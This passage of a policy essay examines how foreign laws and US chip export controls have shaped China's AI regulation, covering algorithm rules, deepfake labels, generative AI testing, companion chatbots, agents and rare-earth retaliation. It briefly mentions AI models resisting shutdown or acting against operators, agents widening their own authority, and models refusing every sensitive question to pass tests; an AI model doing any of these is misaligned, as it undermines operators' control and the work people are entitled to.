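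Officials brought in other Chinese concerns as they wrote the rule. They added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices between the draft and the final text, when the antitrust regulator joined as a co-signatory. Advisers told Sheehan that the protections for delivery workers came from the 2020 magazine exposé and the public anger it caused. American scholarship about algorithms contributed indirectly, because the magazine relied on Chinese sociologists who had built on it, but no Western government had tried to bring this about.

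European law may have indirectly influenced China's first AI rule, which lets people demand an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their rights. The PIPL, which the legislature passed a week before the CAC published the draft rule, contains a very similar right for automated decisions. The PIPL is therefore the most likely immediate source, and some of the GDPR's influence probably reached the rule through it.

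The rule also created the algorithm registry, where companies file details of any algorithm that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Sheehan found two possible origins for the registry. Liu Deliang, a Chinese law professor, called for one in 2016 after a student died following a bogus medical treatment advertised on the search engine Baidu. Later, an expert the CAC consulted on the rule pointed to New York City's new directory of algorithms used by city agencies. Public entries in the two systems look much alike, briefly describing what each algorithm does and sometimes its training data.

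China's government already kept registers of websites, books and even the colour of cars, and the CAC had built one for blockchains in 2019, so it did not need to get the idea of registration from New York. The New York directory might have shown officials what to include in a public entry. If so, they adapted it for a different purpose, since New York's directory helps citizens watch their government and China's registry mainly helps the government watch companies.

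### From deepfakes to labels

American research played a large part in China's early debate about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings made with AI. Chinese state media first mentioned them in August 2018, in a report on an American military project to detect fake videos. Almost every early article cited American work.

The push to regulate came from events in China. In February 2019 an internet user replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from an old television series, and the video spread widely. Two months later a legislative subcommittee announced a ban on faking a person's likeness with information technology. That August the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese app store. In November the CAC and two other agencies required conspicuous labels on false audio and video made with deep learning.

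China's first labelling duty could not have come from the EU's AI Act, because it was 17 months older than the European Commission's proposal for the Act. That proposal, published in April 2021, included a duty to disclose deepfakes. American discussion of deepfakes might still have made Chinese officials quicker to see the danger.

Sheehan traced the vocabulary of the later rule to a Chinese company. Tencent had plans for AI-generated entertainment, and in May 2020 its research institute published a report arguing that the word "deepfake" unfairly stigmatised a useful technology. It proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term that had never appeared in state media. The CAC adopted the term and a broad definition of it that included generated text and image enhancement, so Tencent may have brought wider regulation on itself. The report had a long section on American and European bills, which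 shows how foreign ideas can reach officials through a company that wants lighter rules.

The 2025 labelling rule made these duties more precise. Its technical standard was ready when the CAC released the rule, and both took effect on the same day, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions* (2026). Companies had waited months for the equivalent details on generative AI. The improvement seems to come more from the CAC's experience with its own earlier rules than from any foreign law.

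### Generative AI

ChatGPT prompted the generative AI rule, but the content of the rule is largely Chinese. The April 2023 draft required training data and answers to be "true and accurate", which no developer of a language model could guarantee. The final version instead requires companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy. It also exempts models that companies do not offer to the public in China, so it does not cover risks from a powerful model that a developer uses only internally.

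Chinese regulators turned the rule's general demands into numerical tests. Before release, a company must ask its model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from subversion of state power to age discrimination, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, as Sheehan (2026) explains in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. Developers also sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information, according to Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. An October 2023 draft included a separate limit on refusals, which would have stopped companies from passing by making their models decline every sensitive question.

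Western developers also test models before release, and a foreign safety researcher would recognise the Chinese procedure of writing risky prompts, grading the answers and setting a pass mark. The important difference is what counts as a failure, since a Chinese model can fail for describing the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown accurately. But the same procedure could be used to test for other dangers. CAC officials understood little about algorithms in 2022, and years of meetings over test results have given them a much better grasp of the technology.

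The rule made some companies wait months for approval and led others to give up on chatbots and move to industrial AI. Sheehan points out that Chinese developers largely caught up with American ones during the same years. He does not think the rules caused this, since talent, capital and compute matter far more. His evidence counts against the claim that compulsory testing must cripple an AI industry, though it doesn't show how fast Chinese companies would have advanced without the testing.

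### Companion chatbots and the Californian precedent

The case for recent American influence is strongest for the companion rule. California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025, and the CAC published its draft rule on 27 December. Both require companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, to direct suicidal users to help, and to suggest a break after long use (every three hours in California, two in China). Singer and Sheehan write that the similarities "might not be a coincidence", because Chinese AI policy experts follow American regulation closely.

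Their caution is reasonable. China had restricted minors' gaming time for years, so a timed reminder is consistent with its own earlier policy. A government safety framework had also listed addiction to human-like AI as a risk in September 2025, before California's bill became law, though Chinese experts could have read the bill by then. The draft itself doesn't settle whether its drafters used a foreign text. The CAC's December 2025 notice lists only Chinese legal bases, but a Chinese regulation would normally cite only Chinese law either way.

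The evidence that American events mattered is better. Chinese policy discussions often cite the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.ai chatbot. China had its own cases too, including a 75-year-old man who, according to Asia Times, wanted to leave his wife after falling in love with an AI-generated avatar. If the Florida case alerted Chinese regulators, they learned from American experience rather than American governance.

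The final text, which the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026, moved further from the Californian law. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* compares it with the draft. The agencies narrowed the rule to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, which leaves out customer service, study aids and office assistants. They dropped a requirement for a human to take over the conversation when a user mentioned self-harm, and added a ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors. The draft required separate consent before a company trained a model on any user's conversations, but the final rule requires it only for sensitive personal information.

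Even where the duties look alike, China relies more on officials and less on courts to enforce them than California does. Californians can sue a company for damages, which leaves the company some freedom in how it prevents harm. In China, the company must submit a security assessment to provincial regulators, including when its service passes a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and app stores must check the service's paperwork.

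### Agents

China issued policy guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026, but ministries and standards bodies still have to turn them into detailed duties. The CAC said officials were responding to the arrival of phone assistants and other agents that act for their users. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the guidelines are the first Chinese policy to treat agents as a subject of regulation in their own right rather than as one more use of language models.

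Singapore published a framework for agents in January 2026, four months before China's guidance, but this is poor evidence that China copied it. A University of Hong Kong notice stresses that China's approach is top-down and names 19 priority uses, including energy, healthcare and the courts, while Singapore's is bottom-up. China's cybersecurity standards committee later did more technical work, consulting on security requirements for interactions between agents from 29 July to 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026). Foreign engineers might find it easier to influence such a standard than the political guidance above it, because agents made in different countries will need to work together.

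### Why China has no general AI law

The EU's AI Act covers most uses of AI in one law. Chinese officials prefer rules that are "small, fast, flexible". They regulate one application at a time, reuse tools such as the registry, and issue another rule when the last one proves inadequate. Sheehan found that Chinese analysts had hoped to learn from the AI Act before writing their first rules, but the EU moved too slowly. The EU may have lost some influence through this delay alone.

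European ideas have had more effect on scholars' proposals for a general law. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would prepare a draft. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences soon published its own version, which lawyers and China specialists discussed in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). The group proposed a "negative list" of risky products that would need a government permit, with lighter duties for everything else. The scholars seem to have taken the idea of sorting AI by risk from Europe, but China already used negative lists to control investment, and the EU generally does not require a government permit for high-risk AI.

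A March 2024 draft by another group placed special duties on "critical AI", including foundation models above a certain level of compute, parameters or use. Three months earlier, EU negotiators had agreed to put extra duties on the most powerful general-purpose models and to use training compute as a test. This similarity is more distinctive than a general division into high and low risk, but it is between an EU law and a proposal with no legal force.

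Chinese scholars keep revising these texts, and recent additions deal with problems that the AI Act barely addresses. *PRC National People's Congress Gathers Inputs for 2027 AI Law Draft* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a Chinese news report on a version that Zhejiang University released in November. This version would let users set an agent's task, powers and time limit, and would forbid the agent to widen its own authority. For example, an agent asked to compare prices at two restaurants could not go on to order a meal. The draft also covers disputes in which one company's agent tries to operate another company's app.

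The official plans for 2026 put a general AI law back on the agenda but set no date for it. The State Council called for faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The legislature's standing committee told the relevant bodies to research and draft legislation, and said it would schedule a review as circumstances allowed. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended the wait in the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily in July. He argued that industries use AI so differently that a law covering all of them could end up as empty principles, whereas narrow rules, court cases and local trials would give legislators experience to draw on.

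His reasons are plausible, and China regulated the internet in the same order, with years of narrow rules before the Cybersecurity Law of 2017. But delay also suits a government that wants AI to support a weak economy. Zhi wanted the law to put innovation first. *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (China Daily, 2026), the English version of the interview, lists making data, algorithms and computing power easier to use first among the priorities for the next three to five years. A general law might take categories from the AI Act and still aim mainly at faster growth.

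### The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

China's closest counterpart to Western texts on frontier AI is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the standards committee TC260 and its partners released in September 2025. It is a guide to risks and countermeasures, with no penalties. The risks include loss of human control over AI and the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Two months earlier, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had singled out both of these risks, along with cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The international declaration that China signed at Britain's AI summit in 2023 had also warned about problems controlling AI and about risks in biotechnology and cybersecurity.

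Part of this overlap is older than the foreign texts. Xi Jinping said in 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and Chinese ethical norms of 2021 stated that humans should keep control over AI. In Chinese policy, "controllable" can also mean that China does not depend on foreign suppliers. The older statements show that Chinese officials wanted control over technology without Western prompting. The more specific fear that a very capable system might escape its makers' control probably owes more to an international scientific debate in which Chinese researchers also took part. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reported that safety had risen among Beijing's priorities but remained tied to technological progress and rivalry with other countries.

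Other parts of the framework have no real counterpart in Western safety texts. Wong and Fedasiuk note that it treats threats to "ideological safety" as a risk and makes national sovereignty a governing principle. It also counts non-interference in a country's political and social system among the principles of trustworthy AI. ChinaTalk's *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends* found a warning in the framework that AI might challenge the existing social order, including traditional views on having children. The framework also uses the phrase "values alignment". Western researchers usually use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, but in China it can also mean keeping a model's answers within the Party's political line.

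The September 2025 list's warning about addiction to human-like AI became a draft regulation within about three months and a binding one within ten. The list also included loss of control, but China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, chatbots, labels and companions contain no comparable requirement to test whether a model could resist shutdown or act against its operators. One reason may be that officials can already see lonely teenagers and worried parents, whereas they would have to act on loss of control before it happened. So far, Chinese regulators have adopted the international concern about frontier AI in principle but have not made it a legal duty with penalties.

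### The state, companies and society

Xuechen Chen of Northeastern University London and Lu Xu of Lancaster University argue that regulators, companies and society together shape China's controls on AI, according to a summary of their study in Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven*. ByteDance and DeepSeek, for example, help to set limits through self-regulation and commercial strategy, and consumers' expectations and cultural norms give companies their own reasons to moderate content. If Chen and Xu are right, foreign ideas have more ways to influence the rules than they would if Chinese leaders dictated every one.

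Sheehan's evidence supports much of this. The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation and asks some of them to draft parts of the text. A draft then goes to other ministries and usually to the public. An adviser mentioned New York's directory at the consultation stage. Foreign officials have no role in this process, but foreign ideas can enter it if a Chinese scholar or company finds them useful.

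Chen and Xu are right that many groups help shape the rules, but the Party still decides which of them to listen to, and on which subjects. Tencent could change the name of a regulation but could not stop it. Commercial self-regulation is also hard to separate from state control when a company knows that the CAC can remove its app from every store, as ByteDance learned in 2018.

The treatment of delivery workers shows that limit. They gained some protection from an algorithm, but not the right to organise against the company that ran it or the officials who oversaw it. Officials responded to public anger by telling platforms to loosen their delivery times, and engineers at one platform made this a top priority. In the same period, police often detained drivers who led strikes.

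### Limits on the state

Chinese drafters have taken foreign material most readily when it gave officials another tool. The GDPR supplied legal concepts and duties for companies, and international safety texts probably contributed to a list of risks. American practice may have influenced the registry and the companion rule, though the evidence for this is much weaker. In each case, China could adopt the idea without giving anyone outside the party-state power over it.

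China has not borrowed foreign restrictions on government in the same way. The EU's AI Act bans some forms of social scoring and limits police use of live facial recognition in public places, although it has exceptions for serious crime and does not cover national security. China's main AI rules bind companies that serve the public and place no similar limits on the police. Sheehan concludes that Chinese citizens get meaningful protection from companies but not from the party-state. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, finds the same position in China's proposals for global governance, which stress sovereignty and state control and pay little attention to nongovernmental groups.

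The PIPL's drafters had studied European law and wrote a section on state bodies, so ignorance does not explain why they created no independent regulator to supervise those bodies. A better-written European statute would probably not have changed that choice.

China is much more likely to adopt some foreign proposals for frontier AI than others. Chinese regulators could add a test for dangerous biological knowledge to the procedures they already use for political content, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would keep control of the results. The Party would find it far harder to accept an independent body with access to the government's own AI systems, because that would mean letting someone else check its power.

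## Export controls: what happened when chips were withheld

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to chips for training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. China cannot yet make equivalent chips in large numbers, so these controls have put more pressure on Chinese AI than any other Western measure. They should therefore be the case in AI policy where coercion is most likely to work.

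American officials designed the controls to deny China a capability. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* lists choking off China's access to the future of AI first among the reasons for the 2022 and 2023 rules. Washington has not publicly offered to lift the controls if China adopts a particular AI safety rule. The controls are therefore a good test of whether outside pressure can slow Chinese AI, but only an indirect test of whether it can change Chinese AI policy.

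### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence, mainly by their speed. It measures this as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Officials almost always refuse licence applications under a "presumption of denial", but weigh each sale under "case-by-case review".

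The first rules, of 7 October 2022, covered chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connection and sold China the modified chips as the A800 and H800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls relying on connection speed a mistake, partly because a manufacturer could understate the speed or sell a chip whose speed the buyer could adjust later. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explains. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under one of the new limits.

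The controls also cover chipmaking machines, since China could otherwise use them to make the chips it cannot buy. In December 2024 BIS restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, along with high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. It also added 140 organisations to its Entity List of restricted buyers, according to Axios' *Commerce Department hits China with sweeping export controls* (2024).

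Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and many chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. The United States restricts exports of these products through "foreign direct product" rules, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. In December 2024, it extended this claim to more foreign-made machines, on the grounds that they contained chips subject to American controls. Countries such as Japan and the Netherlands could get exemptions by adopting similar controls.

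For four years, Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company under US restrictions, used Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers. In January 2026, the US House of Representatives passed a bill against such arrangements. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) expected the bill to bring closer scrutiny of cloud companies with Chinese customers.

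A BIS rule on rented computing took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones. That is about 760 H200s. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined TPP of about 32 million. The threshold is therefore high enough to exempt ordinary business use but too low to exempt training a competitive model.

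The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though American companies operating there are exempt. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The full effect on Chinese developers will therefore appear only in 2027.

### A policy that moved both ways

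The US government has wanted to deny China advanced chips while letting American companies earn money there. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS described the tension between these goals when the second set of rules came out (CNAS, 2023). The balance between them has shifted several times since 2025.

| Date | American decision | Chinese access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest AI chips and the machines to make them | Tighter |
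| October 2023 | New thresholds that catch the A800 and H800 | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Limits on more machines and on high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of chips and of some closed models' weights | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announcement that BIS will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
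| July 2025 | Promise to license H20 sales | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased license review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, subject to conditions. The seller had to certify that exports would not delay any American order. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples. The easier review applied only to exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States first, where the government charged a 25% tariff on them.

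The same rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China. A Chinese company might get a licence to install H200s in Beijing, but would probably be refused one for a data centre it owned in Malaysia. Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May that the licence requirement applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries worldwide.

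Licences did not lead quickly to deliveries, and by July the main obstacle was in Beijing. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July.

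These reversals help in judging the controls' effects. If Chinese officials promoted domestic chips only because the United States withheld better ones, they should have promoted them less when sales resumed. But the reversals also make it hard to attribute a change in China to any one rule. A chip works for years and a large model takes months to train, so models released in 2025 could depend on chips bought legally under the 2022 rules. Companies also stockpiled when they expected a restriction, which would hide its effect at first and exaggerate it once the stock ran out.

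### Chips that reached China anyway

Nvidia sold about one million H20s to China in 2024, by a common industry estimate. An H20 has about 15% of the raw computing speed (TPP) of an H100, which the first rules had kept out, so a million H20s were equivalent to about 150,000 H100s on that measure. But the H20 has fast memory, so it runs trained models better than this comparison suggests.

Smugglers may have brought in a similar amount of computing power. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to work from indirect evidence such as court cases, resellers' advertisements and trade data. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at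 least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. On the same day President Trump said that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers.

Chinese companies could rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them in. A photo caption in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. After the November rule, Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting one of Nvidia's newer B300 chips fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. This 7% fall is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, but a few weeks of prices are weak evidence.

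### Huawei and Chinese-made chips

Huawei's history is the best before-and-after evidence that American controls can hold back Chinese hardware. In 2019 Huawei launched the Ascend 910, made by TSMC in Taiwan, and advertised it as about twice as fast as Nvidia's leading AI chip of the time. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. By 2025 Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, was about a third as fast as Nvidia's best. Huawei might have fallen behind anyway, since Nvidia improved quickly, but losing access to TSMC, the world's best chip manufacturer, must account for much of the change.

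Huawei then turned to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. In September 2023 analysts found that Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone contained a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. The export controls had aimed to stop China at 14 or 16 nanometres, which is less advanced. CSIS calls the phone the most dramatic demonstration that American officials had underestimated China's ability to work around technical limits.

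Making such chips in large numbers is harder. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. American officials have an interest in a low estimate, because it suggests the controls work. But Huawei's output also depended on foreign parts. CSIS researchers estimated that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for Huawei through an intermediary that hid the real customer. Each 910C uses two dies. Huawei also relied on high-bandwidth memory it had bought abroad before the December 2024 restrictions.

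Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend chips and is about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's 72-chip equivalent of the same year. It also uses about four times as much electricity, but China has ample power. The bigger problem is that the system needs more than five times as many chips, and SMIC's capacity limits how many Huawei can get.

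A chip can also be fast on paper but hard to use for training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, met repeated technical problems, and returned to Nvidia's chips for training while using Huawei's to run the model. Chinese chips have since gained ground at home. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, argued in August that it was already too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market. Official import restrictions helped domestic chips gain that position, so market share alone is weak evidence of their quality.

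China still lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that companies elsewhere use to make the most advanced chips. ASML is the only supplier and has never been allowed to sell them to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a state-backed project in Shenzhen had built a prototype but had not yet made working chips with it.

### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers often say they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used up most of his team's compute, whereas OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less.

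The November rule may make the shortage worse. Unnamed people familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, as The Business Times reported. That complete cut-off had not yet happened, and Moonshot might get licences for some of its computing or find more in China.

Z.ai's delayed flagship model shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of chips. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters, in November. One source said the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic use to protect their models and which are separate from export controls. The source also said new limits on computing could push the release into early 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter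 model that it says performs as well as models three or four times as large. If so, scarcity is also pushing Chinese developers to use their computing power more efficiently.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* makes a similar point about the two kinds of pressure arriving together. Any slowdown in 2027 will be hard to attribute to the November rule alone. The best test would compare Chinese developers that relied heavily on foreign data centres with those that did not, but companies rarely disclose where they train their models.

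### How Beijing responded on chips

China's drive for self-reliance began long before the chip controls. Its national semiconductor fund, usually called the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014, 204 billion in its second in 2019, and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in its third in May 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. This fits the view that the controls accelerated an existing policy, but the second round also followed American restrictions on the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. Only the first round came before serious American pressure, and one round is too little to tell how the fund would have grown without that pressure.

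The clearest change in China's policy concerns Nvidia. Before 2022 the Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry but let companies buy as many Nvidia chips as they liked. In the summer of 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding would have to use Chinese chips.

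Chinese officials were similarly reluctant about the much stronger H200. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 chips. James reported that their American licences allowed up to 100,000 each, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In November Nvidia announced that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and had stopped shipping them, but it did not explain why it had stopped.

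Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales would come to only $4,000 for each of those chips, and an H200 normally costs tens of thousands of dollars. Some of the chips may have been sold in other quarters or not yet been paid for, or the estimate may be too high. If the estimate is right, the chips equal about 3.5% of the world's AI computing power, based on the total estimated in Stanford HAI's 2026 report. Part of China's shortage in late 2026 was therefore due to Beijing's own choice rather than American controls.

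This choice is some of the best evidence that the controls changed Chinese policy. Beijing did not return to its old permissiveness when the United States relaxed the controls, perhaps because a supplier that has cut off sales once could do so again. Another plausible reason is that by 2025 Huawei and others could serve part of the market, which made it easier for officials to favour them. Officials might have done this eventually even if Nvidia had always been free to sell. The controls probably brought the decision forward, but nobody knows by how many years.

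### Rare earths and the 2025 truce

China also learned to restrict exports that its rivals need. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, electronics and weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them after Trump raised tariffs. Some foreign car factories soon stopped production for lack of magnets. When Washington agreed in July to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to a deal over those magnets.

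A second exchange followed in the autumn. On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. According to Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications*, the rule extended restrictions on listed companies to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed entities. This brought many more Chinese companies under the controls. On 9 October China announced export licence requirements for five more rare earths, with case-by-case review for materials used in advanced chips. It also claimed authority over some goods made in other countries if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value.

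That last provision closely resembles the American rules on foreign-made goods, which Chinese officials had objected to for years. China copied a way of applying pressure that had nothing to do with AI safety.

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce when they met on 30 October. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its October restrictions for the same period. The April rare-earth licences and the main American chip controls stayed in force. Given the timing, each side very likely changed its policy because of the other's pressure. This is stronger evidence of influence than almost anything in China's domestic AI rules, but the two governments mainly suspended measures they had introduced within the previous five weeks.

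The timing was even clearer in an earlier episode. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment. China must have prepared the ban in advance, but the timing leaves little doubt that the US restrictions triggered it.

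### China's controls on its own AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The draft is part of a wider revision of China's catalogue of controlled technologies that would add 40 entries, banning 14 from export and restricting 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the banned items would include core technology from large models trained on important sensitive national data, and from agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or central government work.

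The commerce ministry's draft controls left wide exemptions. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and the controls would not cover technology already made public in open-source releases or academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Licensing would be simpler for open-source exports. Companies have had to register certain overseas transfers since the day the draft appeared. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, within a week of that date, an account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing.

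American controls probably influenced this draft, but other causes are also plausible. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) gives the official position that the revision is routine and aimed at no particular country. China has had such a catalogue for decades, and in 2020 it added recommendation algorithms while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok. A country also has more reason to restrict AI exports once it has AI worth protecting, with or without American chip controls.

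The United States set a partial precedent for controlling models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced licences for the weights, or trained parameters, of certain advanced closed models. BIS never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026, a month after China published its draft. Neither government restricted published models, but this is weak evidence that China copied the American rule, because neither could have recalled those models.

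The Chinese commerce ministry said the new controls were meant to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own and threaten critical infrastructure. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had worried Beijing, so foreign AI progress seems to have affected Chinese policy on dangerous capabilities, though Mythos was a product, not a governance effort. The draft rules would limit who abroad can obtain such systems, but would not require Chinese developers to test for these capabilities or stop building them.

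### Have the controls preserved an American lead?

Supporters of the controls argue that Chinese developers would have caught up by now if they could have bought unlimited chips. They can point to Huawei's lost ground, America's much larger stock of computing power, and complaints from Chinese developers. Critics reply that the gap between released Chinese and American models has remained small despite four years of controls.

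Both arguments depend on how large the gap would have been without the controls. Epoch AI's average lag of seven months covers only years after the first controls, so it provides no earlier baseline. A steady gap could mean that the controls had no effect, or that they offset China's growing talent and investment. Europe is a rough comparison, since its companies could buy Nvidia chips freely and still produced very few notable models. Access to chips is not enough to create a leading AI industry, but China has many more strong developers than Europe who would know how to use them.

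The controls have probably slowed China by an unknown amount, particularly on work that needs a lot of computing, but Chinese developers are still following closely. The controls' effect may grow as older Nvidia chips wear out and rented ones become harder to get, or shrink as Huawei and SMIC improve.

### Do they give the United States bargaining power?

The 2025 deals show that China will trade for relief from some American controls. But the United States received rare earths and magnets, which it had been able to buy before the dispute. It did not ask in those deals for safety tests, limits on dangerous models or access for inspectors. Supporters can fairly say that nobody has tried to use chips to get such concessions, though critics have reason to doubt that China would agree to them.

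The H200 episode also suggests that offering chips would influence Beijing less than it would have in 2022. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government let in only some. Newer chips, chipmaking machines or continued access to foreign data centres might tempt Beijing more, but American officials would be most reluctant to give those up. American policy on the H20 also changed twice within four months, so Chinese negotiators might hesitate to accept lasting limits on their AI in return for licences that a later administration could withdraw.

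### Substitution and safety talks

China has put more effort into replacing American chips, as critics of the controls say. This defeats the purpose of the controls only if the replacements arrive sooner, and in larger numbers, than the chips China would otherwise have bought. In the short run, China has lost more computing than it has gained, because Huawei's chips are slower and SMIC cannot make enough of them. In the longer run, it could end up with an industry that American controls no longer reach. People who expect the competition to last decades have more reason to worry about that risk than those who expect the next two or three years to be decisive for AI.

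Some evidence supports the claim that export controls damage cooperation on safety. When the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia in July 2025, it cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to carry tracking and location features. Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors". Researchers have proposed similar features for checking compliance with a future AI agreement, because the features could show where large numbers of chips are. The Chinese government now has reason to associate this kind of verification with enforcing American export rules.

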